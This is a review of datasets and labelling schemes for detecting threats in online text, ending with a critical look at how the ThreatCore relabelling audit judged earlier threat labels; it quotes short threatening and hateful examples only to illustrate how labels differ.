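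#### Versions and availability

Hammer, Riegler and colleagues (2019) released the corpus in *THREAT* as the first public dataset with labels of this kind. Hammer gives the number of videos as eight, as do Wester and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues, who cite the 2019 release, give 19. Chen and colleagues also count 1,387 threats, three more than before, but their totals for sentences and comments match the 2016 ones, so the release can't simply have added comments from eleven more videos. Either the 2019 team corrected the number of videos or somebody made a mistake.

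The discrepancy between the two earlier versions is larger. The corpus grew from 24,840 sentences to 28,643, yet the number of violent ones fell from 1,469 to 1,384. Somebody must have relabelled, removed or re-divided some sentences, but Wester and colleagues don't explain the change. Scores on the two versions are therefore only roughly comparable.

The data seems to be available again. Bruni and colleagues left it out of *ThreatCore*, published in May 2026, because the access links were missing or didn't work. The *THREAT* page on the website of Simula, a Norwegian research institute, now offers the entire corpus as one zip file and lists June 2026 as the date of its last update.

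### InViS and its three coders

Chen and colleagues built InViS to cover more than one platform. They took 30,000 posts in roughly equal parts from political forums on Reddit, from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with the American right, and from incels.is, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Three coders judged every post against the World Health Organization's definition of violence, and a post counted as violent if at least two of them judged that it met the definition.

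Only 243 posts, or 0.8%, were violent under Chen and colleagues' definition. Parler supplied 158 of them, the incel forum 73 and Reddit 12. Reddit's number may be low partly because its moderators remove violent posts. Chen and colleagues describe incel forums as hotbeds of misogyny, racism and violent fantasies, but fewer than 1% of the posts they sampled there were violent under their definition. A hate speech detector could therefore flag a large part of that forum without helping much to locate the threats.

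The three coders disagreed about 676 posts and agreed on the other 97.7%. This raw agreement was almost the same as on the YouTube sentences, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was only 0.48. Kappa was lower because the agreement expected by chance was about 97% in InViS, where almost no posts were violent, compared with about 72% in the YouTube sample, where a sixth of the sentences were.

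If every post received three yes-or-no votes, these figures and the kappa of 0.48 imply that all three coders saw violence in roughly 200 posts, exactly two did in about 40, and only one did in about 630. In most disagreements, then, only one coder saw a threat, and the majority vote labelled the post non-violent. A classifier that flags such a post is marked wrong, even though one trained coder made the same judgement.

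Chen and colleagues sort the disagreements into four kinds:

- whether an implied threat counts in the way an explicit one does;
- how credible a threat is, or how likely it is to cause harm;
- whether a post is a threat or merely offensive;
- whether satire or a joke that mentions violence is serious.

They don't give a count for each kind, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from confusing offensiveness with threat. The confusion is notable because these coders had no "offensive" label to choose and had practised together on sample posts until they agreed on how to read the instructions. Even when coders are asked only about threats, a vile post can still feel threatening. The arguments over credibility are also surprising, since the instructions didn't require that a post's author could carry out the threat.

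#### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

Chen and colleagues then tested whether a classifier trained on one of the two datasets would work on the other. They used naive Bayes. Because violent posts are so rare, they took all the violent texts from each dataset and an equal number of random non-violent ones, which made 484 texts for InViS and 2,774 for YouTube. Guessing would be right half the time. The accuracies were:

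| Trained on | Tested on InViS | Tested on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| InViS | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| YouTube | 68.0% | 82.2% |

Chen and colleagues argue that the basic language of violence is similar enough across platforms for a dataset from one to be useful on another, and that data from the platform itself might be only marginally better. The first claim seems right, since both transfer results are well above 50%. The second is too optimistic. On the YouTube sentences, a classifier trained on YouTube beats one trained on InViS by about ten percentage points, though some of that gap may be because the InViS subset is less than a fifth as large. On InViS, the classifier trained on InViS leads by less than six points, with a margin of error of about four.

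Balancing the datasets hides how many false alarms a classifier would raise at the real prevalence of threats. A classifier that correctly classified 73.6% of both violent and non-violent posts would find 179 threats in InViS, but would wrongly flag nearly 7,900 of its 30,000 posts.

Balancing also makes the comparison easy, because a random non-violent post is usually ordinary conversation. A classifier can do well by detecting hostility, without distinguishing threats from other hostile text. The classifiers' mistakes suggest that they relied on overt hostility. They often missed threats made in euphemisms or coded language, and had particular trouble with political threats that alluded to guillotines or past revolutions. A better test would pair the threats with insults, slurs and violent idioms.

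### Urdu, with abuse and threat as separate tasks

A 2021 competition for Urdu classifiers came closer to a direct comparison of the two problems. *Overview of Abusive and Threatening Language Detection in Urdu at FIRE 2021* (Amjad, Zhila and colleagues, 2022) describes its two tasks, each with its own dataset and a yes-or-no label. The abuse dataset had 3,500 tweets, half of them abusive. The threat dataset had 9,950 tweets, of which 1,782 were threatening. The organisers collected tweets by searching Twitter for words from a list of abusive and threatening terms, so even the negative examples tend to contain such words. That makes the data harder to classify than randomly chosen tweets, but it leaves out threats that use none of the listed terms.

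The coders followed Twitter's definitions. Twitter defined abuse as content meant to harass, intimidate or silence someone, and a threat as content meant to threaten someone with violence, to kill or seriously injure them, to intimidate them, or "to use violent language". The definitions overlap because both include intimidation. The last part of the threat definition is about wording, so a coder could apply it to a tweet whose author expresses no intention to hurt anybody.

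The same team won both tasks with the same kind of neural network, a multilingual version of BERT, but its F1 was 0.880 for abuse and only 0.545 for threats. Part of this gap exists because threats were a smaller share of the tweets. A classifier that flagged every tweet would get an F1 of about 0.64 on the abuse test and 0.32 on the threat test. The area under the ROC curve is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of positive examples. It is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The winning team got 0.924 for abuse and 0.810 for threats, so threats do seem to have been harder to classify, though by less than the F1 scores suggest.

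The organisers' word-count classifiers also did worse on threats, scoring around 0.5 compared with 0.786 on abuse. Amjad and colleagues concluded that purely lexical features are too weak for detecting threats. The organisers' BERT classifier, though a more powerful model, scored slightly below both word-count classifiers on threats.

One late entry scored an F1 of 0.805 on threats, but it has no rank because the team submitted it after the organisers had published the test labels. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.657, the lowest of any entry, so the classifier was poor at ranking threats above other tweets. Amjad and colleagues take the F1 score as a sign that current methods can solve the task, which is a generous reading given these problems.

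Because the tasks were separate, coders never had to choose between "abusive" and "threatening" for the same tweet. But the tweets in the threat dataset have no label for abuse, so researchers cannot use them to count how many Urdu threats were also abusive, or how often a classifier mistook an insult for a threat.

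## Schemes that make threats one label within toxicity, hate or abuse

Most datasets that contain threats were built to study hate speech, toxicity or offensive language, with threats labelled as one form of that larger problem. What a classifier can learn from the labels depends on where threats fall in the scheme. If coders look for threats only within hate speech, for example, no other threats in the training data are labelled as threats.

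### Schemes that absorb threats

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) thought that earlier researchers had mistaken a lot of ordinary swearing for hate speech. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, they therefore asked coders to sort tweets into three exclusive classes: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is meant to be derogatory, to humiliate or to insult its members. They added that in extreme cases it may also threaten or incite violence.

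Under this scheme, a threat against an ethnic group gets the same label as a slur against it. A threat against one person over an unpaid debt isn't hate speech, so "I am going to kill you" would probably count as offensive, along with tweets that quote rap lyrics. "I'll be waiting outside your office on Friday" would probably count as neither hate speech nor offensive.

Davidson and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech, so threats without any of those terms never reached the coders. The coders labelled 76% of the 24,802 tweets offensive and only 5% hate speech. The classifier's overall F1 was 0.90, but for hate speech its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. The classifier labelled one tweet merely offensive even though it combined antisemitic abuse with a hint of violence, a warning that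 the reader's time was coming. Davidson and colleagues think such mistakes probably happened because the tweets lacked the terms most strongly associated with hate speech.

Other researchers have drawn the line between hate speech and offensive language almost the opposite way. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, describe a 2022 dataset of 100,000 tweets that labels abuse as hate speech if it threatens or incites violence, and labels insults, humiliation and discrimination as offensive language. "Immigrants are cockroaches" would be hate speech for Davidson and colleagues but offensive language in the 2022 dataset, so merging the two datasets would give a classifier contradictory labels.

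The Offensive Language Identification Dataset, or OLID, combines threats and insults by definition. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, gave coders three questions about each tweet:

1. Is it offensive? Insults, threats and any profanity count.
2. If so, is it a "targeted insult", meaning an insult or threat to someone or something, or is it untargeted swearing?
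3. If it has a target, is that an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation?

Under the first question, a threat counts as offensive however politely it is worded, which avoids one problem with hierarchical schemes. But the second question groups threats with insults. OLID has 4,089 tweets labelled as targeted insults but doesn't record which were threats, and Bruni and colleagues later found hardly any. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to tell attacks on individuals from attacks on groups, but not taunts from death threats. Zampieri and colleagues were mainly interested in the target, since they associated attacks on individuals with cyberbullying and attacks on groups with hate speech.

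The second question also has a gap. If someone tweets that they will shoot somebody today, without swearing or naming a victim, the tweet is neither clearly targeted nor profane. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) extended OLID's scheme to several languages and kept insults and threats under one label.

*Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* describes a competition that groups threats with sexual harassment. Each misogynistic tweet belongs to one of five categories, including "Sexual Harassment & Threats of Violence", which covers sexual advances, requests for sexual favours and the intent to assert physical power over women through threats. The organisers gave one example of harassment, in which a man describes how he wants to touch a woman, and one of a threat, in which a man says he will rape a woman and that she should be scared. In the data, both kinds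 of tweet are labelled "sexual_harassment".

The category contains 396 English and 601 Italian tweets, but the labels don't show how many of them are threats. A classifier could do well on it by recognising sexual vocabulary, and would then probably miss a threat to break a woman's jaw. For English, the coders' agreement was 0.81 on whether a tweet was misogynistic, but 0.45 on the type of misogyny. The organisers blamed overlap between the categories, which made the choice highly subjective.

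#### "Aggressive" in HatEval

HatEval, a competition on hate speech against immigrants and women, has a label that sounds closer to threat. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, describe its 19,600 tweets in English and Spanish. Coders marked a tweet as aggressive or not only if they had already judged it hateful. But the definition of "aggressive", which Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, quote in full, is very broad. A hateful tweet about immigrants is aggressive if it does any of the following:

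- implies or legitimises discriminatory attitudes or policies against them;
- alludes to a threat that their presence or numbers might pose;
- expresses frustration at the privileged treatment they supposedly get;
- refers to violence against them.

Only the last of these involves violence against the target. In the second, the speaker describes the immigrants as a threat, whereas a threat detector needs to find threats made by the speaker. The organisers' example of an aggressive tweet accuses refugees of raping women but doesn't threaten the refugees. They also applied the label to a tweet that proposed cutting off a woman's head, which is at least a call for violence.

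Annotators also seem to have applied the label differently in the two languages. In the test data, 34% of the hateful English tweets about women were labelled aggressive, compared with 93% of the Spanish ones. Some of the difference may be real, since more of the Spanish tweets were aimed at individuals. But the crowd workers were less consistent in Spanish. The platform's confidence score for aggressiveness, which is based on both the workers' agreement and their reliability, was 0.47 for Spanish and 0.73 for English.

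Another dataset, TRAC, has a label for "covert aggression" but none for threats. Fortuna and colleagues quote its definition of covert aggression as an indirect attack, often in insincerely polite language. The office sentence would fit this label, but so would satire and rhetorical questions.

### Threats that aren't toxic

Jigsaw's toxic-comment dataset has a separate label for threats. Its 159,571 Wikipedia comments have six yes-or-no labels, which can apply in any combination: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Fortuna and colleagues found no definitions for the labels and assumed they meant the same as Perspective's, where a threat describes an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on an individual or group.

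The competition's instructions call the labels "types of toxicity", which implies that every threat is also toxic. But Fortuna and colleagues found 22 comments that coders had marked as threats but not as toxic, along with 301 non-toxic insults, 317 non-toxic obscene comments and 54 non-toxic cases of identity hate. They treat all of these as inconsistencies in the data.

That may be unfair to the coders. Jigsaw defines toxicity in terms of rudeness and driving people away, and a threat doesn't have to meet that definition. A coder who thought a comment was threatening but civil would be right to mark only "threat". We can't tell from the count whether the 22 comments were polite threats, jokes or slips. We know about them only because coders could give each label independently. Under a scheme that asks about threats only after a coder has called a comment toxic, all 22 would have been recorded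 as harmless.

#### How the threat class compares with others

Fortuna and colleagues also measured the similarity of 17 categories from six datasets, including those of Davidson and colleagues, HatEval and Jigsaw. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. They averaged the lists for the words in each message to get the message's position, then averaged the positions of the messages in each category to get the category's position.

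Fortuna and colleagues first measured how similar the messages within each category were. Threats in the Jigsaw dataset were the second most uniform of the 17 categories, after the racist tweets in another dataset, and hate speech in Davidson and colleagues' dataset was the least uniform. They conclude that narrow categories such as threats are well defined and that their messages are clearly identifiable. This conclusion is too strong, because the method measures similarity of vocabulary. If coders noticed only the threats that contain words like "kill", the category would look very uniform because the polite threats were missing from it.

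They then compared the categories with each other. Jigsaw's threat category was closest to Jigsaw's own "toxic" category, followed by misogyny and Jigsaw's insults. But threats weren't among the five nearest neighbours of any other category. Threats seem to share vocabulary with general abuse but remain some distance from all the other categories. Some of the closeness between Jigsaw's categories arises because the same Wikipedia comment can be in several of them.

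Finally, Fortuna and colleagues tested how well Perspective's toxicity score separated each category from harmless messages. Threats were among the categories with the lowest F1. This doesn't prove that Perspective missed the threats, because a rare category lowers precision, and with it F1, even when the classifier is no worse. They note that Perspective did better on Jigsaw's larger categories.

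Fortuna and colleagues recommend hierarchical schemes with several classes, partly because general classifiers don't deal with specific categories such as threats. They are right that threats need their own label, but the 22 comments are a good reason not to put it under toxicity.

### Threats as a kind of hate

Several hate speech datasets also have a threat label, but its meaning varies so much that the counts aren't comparable.

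In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) studied implicit hate, meaning hate in coded or indirect language. They collected tweets from American hate groups and their followers, and removed those that a classifier labelled offensive or that contained known swear words or slurs. This should make the dataset a rare source of threats without offensive wording, though a small one, because only 57 of the 4,153 tweets that experts sorted into types of implicit hate were threats.

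ElSherief and colleagues define these threats by a speaker's commitment to a target's pain, injury or damage, as is usual, but also include loss and the violation of rights. Their example, "All immigration of non-whites should be ended", is a demand for a racist policy and doesn't mention violence. Another tweet with the threat label expresses a wish that a man with a gun had been present. A classifier trained on this label would learn to group hostile policy demands and violent wishes with threats.

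The same scheme has a separate label called "incitement to violence", which covers displays of unity and power by the speaker's own group and praise for hate groups or their ideologies, rather than calls for violence. One example is "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" Someone using the label to find posts that urge people to attack someone would get many white-pride slogans.

Because some classes were so small, ElSherief and colleagues trained a classifier on the first labels and used it to find more candidates, then added posts from other datasets. Experts checked the additions, and the number of threats rose from 57 to 666. In a later test of whether tweets were hateful at all, the best classifier missed 5.5% of the threats, compared with 36.3% of the "incitement" tweets. But a similar classifier may have found many of those threats in the first place, and ElSherief and colleagues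 acknowledge that such examples may be easier to classify. The test also didn't measure whether the classifier could tell threats from other hate.

ElSherief and colleagues say that their categories can overlap, yet each tweet gets only one label, so a sarcastic threat must be labelled either irony or a threat. Researchers still use the six classes this way. The best macro-F1 in *SMARTER* was 0.67, for a language model trained on all the training data, but that score averages all six classes and doesn't measure performance on threats alone.

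Three other hate datasets illustrate how little the name of a label reveals:

- The Gab Hate Corpus contains about 27,700 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. ElSherief and colleagues give its two main categories as "Assault on Human Dignity" and "Call for Violence". Bruni and colleagues list 918 threats among 86,529 records. That is about three records per post, so they were probably counting each coder's judgement separately, and the number of threatening posts may be much lower.
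- ETHOS, a collection of YouTube and Reddit comments, distinguishes violent from non-violent hate speech. It has 142 violent comments out of 433. "Violent" is a wider term than "threatening", since people can also call for violence or applaud it.
- A 2021 dataset by Vidgen and others has 41,144 synthetic posts, of which 606 are labelled as threatening. Since the posts are artificial, this proportion says nothing about how common threats are on any platform.

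### Separating threats from incitement

The 2023 taxonomy for the Explainable Detection of Online Sexism, or EDOS, makes a distinction that most of these schemes lack. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, describe 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab. Coders first decided whether a comment was sexist, then put it in one of four categories and one of 11 subcategories. One of the four is "Threats, plans to harm & incitement", and it has two parts:

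- *Threats of harm* express intent, willingness or desire to harm a woman or a group of women. The harm can be physical, sexual, emotional or a violation of privacy.
- *Incitement and encouragement of harm* urges others to harm women, or tries to justify such harm to someone else.

Of the 443 comments in this category, 363 (82%) are incitement and only 80 are threats of harm, so a single "threat" label for both would have covered mostly incitement. The proportion may differ elsewhere, because these Reddit comments came from forums hostile to women, whose members may talk about women more often than to them, and because incitement here includes attempts to justify harm as well as calls for it.

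The boundary between incitement and endorsement is also unclear. The example of incitement is "Raping her would put her in her place", while a comment that rape victims are to blame because of their clothes goes into a separate category for supporting the mistreatment of women. Both comments justify violence without directly telling anyone to commit it.

#### Too few examples to learn from

Finer labels leave fewer examples of each. EDOS has 56 threats of harm in its training data and 16 in its test data, so missing one threat in the test lowers a classifier's recall by more than six percentage points. The best macro-F1 scores in the competition, each from a different team, were 0.87 for whether a comment was sexist, 0.73 for the four categories and 0.56 for the 11 subcategories. *Explaining Matters* (2025) adds training data for the five rarest subcategories, including threats of harm.

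Kirk and colleagues found that the ten best systems rarely confused the threat category with the other three. They suggest that threats are easy to recognise because they are usually explicit. But on the first question, whether a comment is sexist at all, all ten systems missed the same 100 or so of the 970 sexist test comments. These included about nine of the 89 comments in the threat category (10%) and about 7% of those in the derogation category, which includes plain insults. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that threats were easier than insults to recognise as sexist. In one comment that all ten missed, the author asked how to learn to choke a woman.

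### Threats against everyone else

A hate taxonomy has no category for a threat against someone outside a protected group, or for one unrelated to the victim's identity. Suppose a man writes "I am going to kill you" to his neighbour during a dispute over a fence. The coder first decides whether the message attacks a protected group. It does not, so the coder never reaches the question about threats and puts the message in the same class as harmless text.

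When training data labels death threats as acceptable because they don't mention a religion or ethnicity, a classifier may learn that violent language is harmless unless one is mentioned. If it were then used as a general threat detector, it would miss many threats between neighbours, colleagues and former partners.

EDOS defines sexism as abuse directed at women because of their gender, so it does not cover some threats against women. A threat to beat a woman up if she doesn't repay a loan would not count unless her gender also played a part. Coders could mark comments that abused other groups, and by majority vote they did so for 2,098 of the 15,146 non-sexist comments. But the mark shows only that a comment has another target, so it doesn't distinguish a racist death threat from a racist joke.

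A scheme can define abuse broadly and still not separate threats against individuals from insults. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues describe a 2021 scheme for 25,000 Reddit posts that divides abuse by whether it attacks someone's identity, their affiliation or an individual person. Abuse of identity or affiliation can be labelled as threatening, but abuse of a person is subdivided only by whether that person is taking part in the conversation. The message to the neighbour would count as abuse, but it would have the same label as "You are a fucking moron".

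### Threat as a level of intensity

Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues tried to build one taxonomy from the labels in 18 English datasets. It describes each abusive text along separate dimensions, including target, intensity, directness and theme (such as race or religion), rather than placing it in a single tree. Intensity has two values, "threat of physical violence" and "verbal abuse".

This lets coders label the neighbour's message as a threat against an individual without giving it a theme or first proving that it is hateful. A polite threat can qualify too, since the definition of abuse includes language that intimidates people. Directness is a separate question, so coders should in principle be able to mark the office sentence as both a threat and implicit. However, the description of the "threatening" label mentions explicit threats of physical harm, which could lead coders not to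 apply it to the office sentence.

The two values for intensity are mutually exclusive, so a text can't be both a threat and verbal abuse. Coders would have to label "I am going to kill you, you bastard" as a threat and ignore the insult. That is reasonable for a moderator who wants to know the worst thing about a message, but less useful for training a classifier to separate threats from insults, because the classifier needs examples that are both to learn that one doesn't rule out the other.

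Physical threats are further divided into "threatening" and "glorification". "I will kill you" and "You deserve to be exterminated" are both examples of threatening language, although the speaker of the second doesn't say they will do anything. Glorification combines incitement with praise for violence. "Somebody should break his legs" could therefore be labelled threatening, because it resembles the second example, or glorification, because it incites others.

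Counts in the table are for threats alone unless noted otherwise. The Jigsaw figure is from a later collection of 1.7 million comments, each with a threat score instead of a yes-or-no label. Bruni and colleagues converted the scores to labels with a threshold of 0.7.

| Scheme | Parent category | What the label covers | Number of threats | Several labels per text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech | Threats and incitement, as extreme cases of hate speech | No separate count | No |
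| OLID | Offensive language | Insults or threats with a target | No separate count among 4,089 | No, one at each level |
| Misogyny scheme (AMI) | Misogyny | Sexual harassment and threats of violence | No separate count among 997 | No, one type of misogyny |
| HatEval | Hate speech | Aggressiveness, including support for discrimination | No separate count | Yes, but "aggressive" requires hate |
| Jigsaw | Toxicity | Intention to inflict pain, injury or violence | 1,457 in the later collection | Yes |
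| *Latent Hatred* | Implicit hate | Commitment to a target's pain, injury, damage, loss or violation of rights | 57, then 666 after expansion | No |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Hate speech | Calls for violence | 918 records, probably fewer posts | Yes |
| ETHOS | Hate speech | Violent hate speech | 142 violent comments | Yes |
| Vidgen and others, 2021 | Hate speech | Threatening language | 606 | No, one type of hate |
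| EDOS | Sexism | Intent, willingness or desire to harm women | 80, plus 363 for incitement | No |
| Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues | Abuse | Threats of physical violence, including glorification | None, as it is a taxonomy without new data | One for each dimension |

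## What happened when existing threat labels were checked again

Researchers have labelled so many kinds of text as threats that the best way to find out what a dataset contains is to reread it under a single definition. Bruni and colleagues did this for *ThreatCore* and judged that more than half of the texts other researchers had labelled as threats were not threats. However, about half of those rejected texts came from one label in one dataset.

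### How the audit worked

Bruni and colleagues collected public datasets that had some kind of threat label and kept only the texts with that label. After removing duplicates, they had 19,563 texts. They couldn't obtain five other datasets, including the YouTube threat corpus.

The researchers first looked at a sample and found that many of the labels didn't fit their definition, so they relabeled everything. Two annotators, a PhD candidate and a master's student, followed the same written guidelines and independently sorted every text into explicit threat, implicit threat or non-threat. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91.

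Bruni and colleagues then dropped OLID, the offensive-language dataset, because it contained almost no threats. That left 15,691 texts, of which 55.86% were non-threats, 39.07% explicit threats and 5.07% implicit threats. The results for each original label were:

| Dataset and original label | Texts with the label | Explicit threat | Implicit threat | Non-threat | Share of non-threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
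| Jigsaw, threat | 1,457 | 1,076 | 56 | 325 | 22% |
| *Latent Hatred*, threatening | 666 | 149 | 64 | 453 | 68% |
| Vidgen and others, threatening | 606 | 476 | 47 | 83 | 14% |
| Gab Hate Corpus, threat | 918 | 329 | 88 | 494 | 54% |
| ETHOS, violence | 142 | 108 | 11 | 23 | 16% |
| *BREE-HD*, sexist threat | 900 | 818 | 72 | 10 | 1% |
| *BREE-HD*, non-sexist threat | 1,193 | 83 | 10 | 1,100 | 92% |
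| ThreatGram101, judicial threat | 4,658 | 90 | 58 | 4,510 | 97% |
| ThreatGram101, non-judicial threat | 5,393 | 3,206 | 403 | 1,784 | 33% |
| OLID, targeted insult (dropped) | 4,088 | 15 | 6 | 4,067 | 99.5% |

Seven of the Gab texts have no new label, and the relabelled texts without OLID total 15,926, which is 235 more than the published figure. Bruni and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may be due to texts that appear in more than one dataset. It is too small to change any of the percentages much.

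### Labels that were wider than "threat"

Bruni and colleagues describe the results as evidence of "substantial label noise and conceptual inconsistencies", which are different problems. Label noise means that a coder misapplied the scheme, but in many of these cases the coder probably correctly applied a scheme that covered more than threats.

The clearest example is OLID, whose label covers insults as well as threats, so a coder was right to give it to "You are a fucking moron". The recheck found 21 threats among the 4,088 tweets with this label, so a classifier trained on OLID would be trained on about 194 other tweets with the label for each threat.

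*ThreatCore*'s annotators rejected 68% of the tweets from *Latent Hatred*, whose threat label also covered hostile policy demands. Among the 213 they accepted, explicit threats outnumbered implicit ones by more than two to one. A dataset of implicit hate can contain many explicit threats because "implicit" describes the hatred, and someone can write plainly about killing people without using a slur or a swear word.

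#### Calls for violence on Gab

The Gab coders were looking for calls for violence, not threats. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) phrases this label as a question about whether a post incites or encourages physical harm.

This can explain only part of Gab's 54%, because *ThreatCore*'s annotators accepted some calls for violence as threats, such as "He needs to be tortured". Bruni and colleagues' counting method may also have contributed. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) confirms that the 86,529 records they list for the corpus are individual annotations, made by 18 coders.

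If Bruni and colleagues also took their 918 threats from individual annotations, a post needed only one coder's vote to be included, even if the other coders saw no call for violence in it. The Gab coders disagreed a lot. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) reports a Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, of only 0.25 for the corpus, although that figure is for hate speech in general. Under a majority vote, many of the 494 rejected texts might never have been labelled as calls for violence.

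#### Judicial threats on Telegram

ThreatGram101 has the greatest influence on the overall result. *ThreatGram 101* (Ravi and Yuan, 2024) sorts 15,076 replies from 17 channels on the messaging service Telegram into no threat, judicial threat and non-judicial threat. Two-thirds of the replies have one of the two threat labels. In InViS, fewer than 1% of the posts are violent, although Chen and colleagues also drew on lightly moderated platforms. Ravi and Yuan must have selected hostile replies, used the word "threat" very broadly, or both.

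The judicial label often covers political slogans and demands for punishment, such as "Lock her up!", and *ThreatCore*'s annotators rejected 97% of the replies that had it. Rejecting them is sensible if the aim is to find threats of violence. But in an earlier study, *Exploring Multi-Level Threats in Telegram Data with AI-Human Annotation* (2023), Ravi and three colleagues wanted to measure threats against voting, public officials and institutions in the United States, and proposed a scale from 0 to 5. Someone studying pressure on election officials has good reason to record demands to jail them, even when nobody has mentioned hurting them.

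The published definition includes punishment, so the annotators seem to have rejected these demands under their unwritten rule about arrest and prison. Excluding OLID, the 4,510 rejected judicial threats make up 51% of the non-threats in the table. About half of the apparent mislabelling therefore comes from a category that Ravi and Yuan had deliberately kept separate from other threats.

### Labels that were probably wrong

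*ThreatCore*'s annotators rejected only 1% of the sexist threats in *BREE-HD*, which Bruni and colleagues list as BRET-HD, but 92% of the non-sexist ones. A broad labelling scheme can't explain this, because Bruni and colleagues based their definition of a threat on the one *BREE-HD*'s creators used.

Both labels come from the same dataset and supposedly have the same definition, so something seems to have gone wrong with the second, "non-sexist-threat". Bruni and colleagues found that tweets with this label were mostly insults and abuse, with no clear intention to hurt anyone. The original coders may have used "threat" for any hostile tweet that wasn't sexist. Or somebody may have misread the label, which could mean either a threat that isn't sexist or anything other than a sexist threat. The first meaning is more likely, since the abstract of *BREE-HD* refers to "sexist and non-sexist threats".

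The *BREE-HD* classifier was 97% accurate on data with these labels. *ThreatCore*'s annotators disagreed with the original labels on at least 1,110 of the 5,888 tweets, so a classifier that always agreed with the annotators would be at most 81% accurate when scored against the original labels on the full dataset. If *ThreatCore*'s annotators are right, the *BREE-HD* classifier could have reached 97% only by learning to label insults as threats.

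The Jigsaw comments are a milder case because Jigsaw's label is close in meaning to *ThreatCore*'s, so some of the 325 rejected comments were probably mislabelled. But the number rejected depends partly on Bruni and colleagues' choice of 0.7 as the threshold score for a threat. A lower threshold would have let in more doubtful comments, and the annotators would probably have rejected a larger share.

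Bruni and colleagues say these comments come from Wikipedia, but they seem to have confused the dataset they used, Jigsaw Unintended Bias, with an older Jigsaw dataset of Wikipedia comments. The comments in Jigsaw Unintended Bias come from Civil Comments, a defunct service that ran comment sections for news sites. This doesn't affect the relabelling, but it matters for judging where a classifier trained on the data is likely to work, since people arguing over an encyclopedia article write differently from people reacting to the news.

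The annotators also rejected 1,784 of ThreatGram101's non-judicial threats, more than under any other label in the final dataset except the judicial one. Bruni and colleagues don't describe the content of these rejected threats. In Ravi's 2023 study, a language model labelled the replies first and experts then checked its work. If Ravi and Yuan labelled ThreatGram101 in a similar way, some of the rejected labels may have been model mistakes that the experts missed.

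The annotators accepted 84% of the violent comments in ETHOS, more than its broad label would suggest. They accepted 86% of the posts in the dataset by Vidgen and others, perhaps because those posts are artificial and their writers knew which category they were writing for.

### How much the 56% depends on the choice of datasets

ThreatGram101 supplies 63% of the relabelled texts, so the overall percentage mostly reflects what two researchers meant by a threat on Telegram. The share of non-threats changes a great deal when datasets or labels are added or removed:

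| Texts counted | Non-threats |
|---|---|
| All labels, including OLID | 64% |
| All labels except OLID | 55% |
| Without OLID or ThreatGram101 | 42% |
| Without OLID or the judicial threats | 38% |
| Without OLID, the judicial threats or *BREE-HD*'s non-sexist threats | 31% |

The 56% figure is an average that weights each dataset by the number of texts it contributed. It could easily be misread as the share of all threat labels that are wrong, which Bruni and colleagues do not claim. If each of the nine labels in the final dataset counts equally, the median share of non-threats is 33%.

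A detector trained on data in which a third of the threat labels are wrong would learn to treat many insults, slogans and hostile opinions as threats. The variation between labels matters more than the average, because nobody can correct for it without reading the texts. Almost all of the sexist threats in *BREE-HD* are usable, while nearly all of the non-sexist ones are something else, and a developer couldn't learn this from the label names.

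### Threats that earlier coders missed

The annotators read only texts already labelled as threats or put in a category that included them, so they could find false alarms but not missed threats. The audit therefore estimates the precision of the old labels, judged by *ThreatCore*'s definition, but not their recall.

Jigsaw's collection has about 1.7 million comments. Bruni and colleagues checked only the 1,457 with high threat scores and confirmed 1,132 as threats. The rate of threats among the other comments is unknown, but if it were one in a thousand, about 1,700 threats would have been missed.

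Implicit threats are especially likely to be missing, because a coder looking for violence can easily overlook "I'll be waiting outside your office on Friday". Only 11% of the threats that *ThreatCore*'s annotators confirmed in the old datasets were implicit, whereas Christensen classed 75% of the threatening messages in the Danish court cases as indirect. "Implicit" and "indirect" aren't identical categories, and a stalker's messages to one victim differ from comments on a political channel. But part of the gap may exist because the original coders missed implicit threats. Jigsaw's 0.7 threshold makes this worse if veiled threats tend to score lower.

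A random sample of texts without threat labels would have allowed a rough estimate of recall. It would also have made the annotators' task more neutral by making the original labels harder to guess. They were checking only suspected threats, and someone who has just read a few hundred slogans and insults in such a list may start to expect that the next text isn't a threat either.

### Why the two annotators agreed so closely

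The kappa of 0.91 is far higher than the 0.48 that Chen and colleagues reported for InViS. Much of the difference comes from how common threats were in the two collections. If both *ThreatCore* annotators used the three labels in about the proportions of the relabelled data, they would agree by chance on about 47% of the texts. A kappa of 0.91 would then mean they agreed on about 95% of the texts, slightly less than the 97.7% in InViS.

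Even with 95% agreement, the annotators disagreed on about 750 texts, almost as many as the 796 implicit threats in the relabelled data. Bruni and colleagues don't explain how the annotators settled these disagreements. They also report only one kappa for all three classes, so the annotators may have agreed almost perfectly on slogans and plain death threats but poorly on implicit threats. A separate kappa for implicit threats would be more informative.

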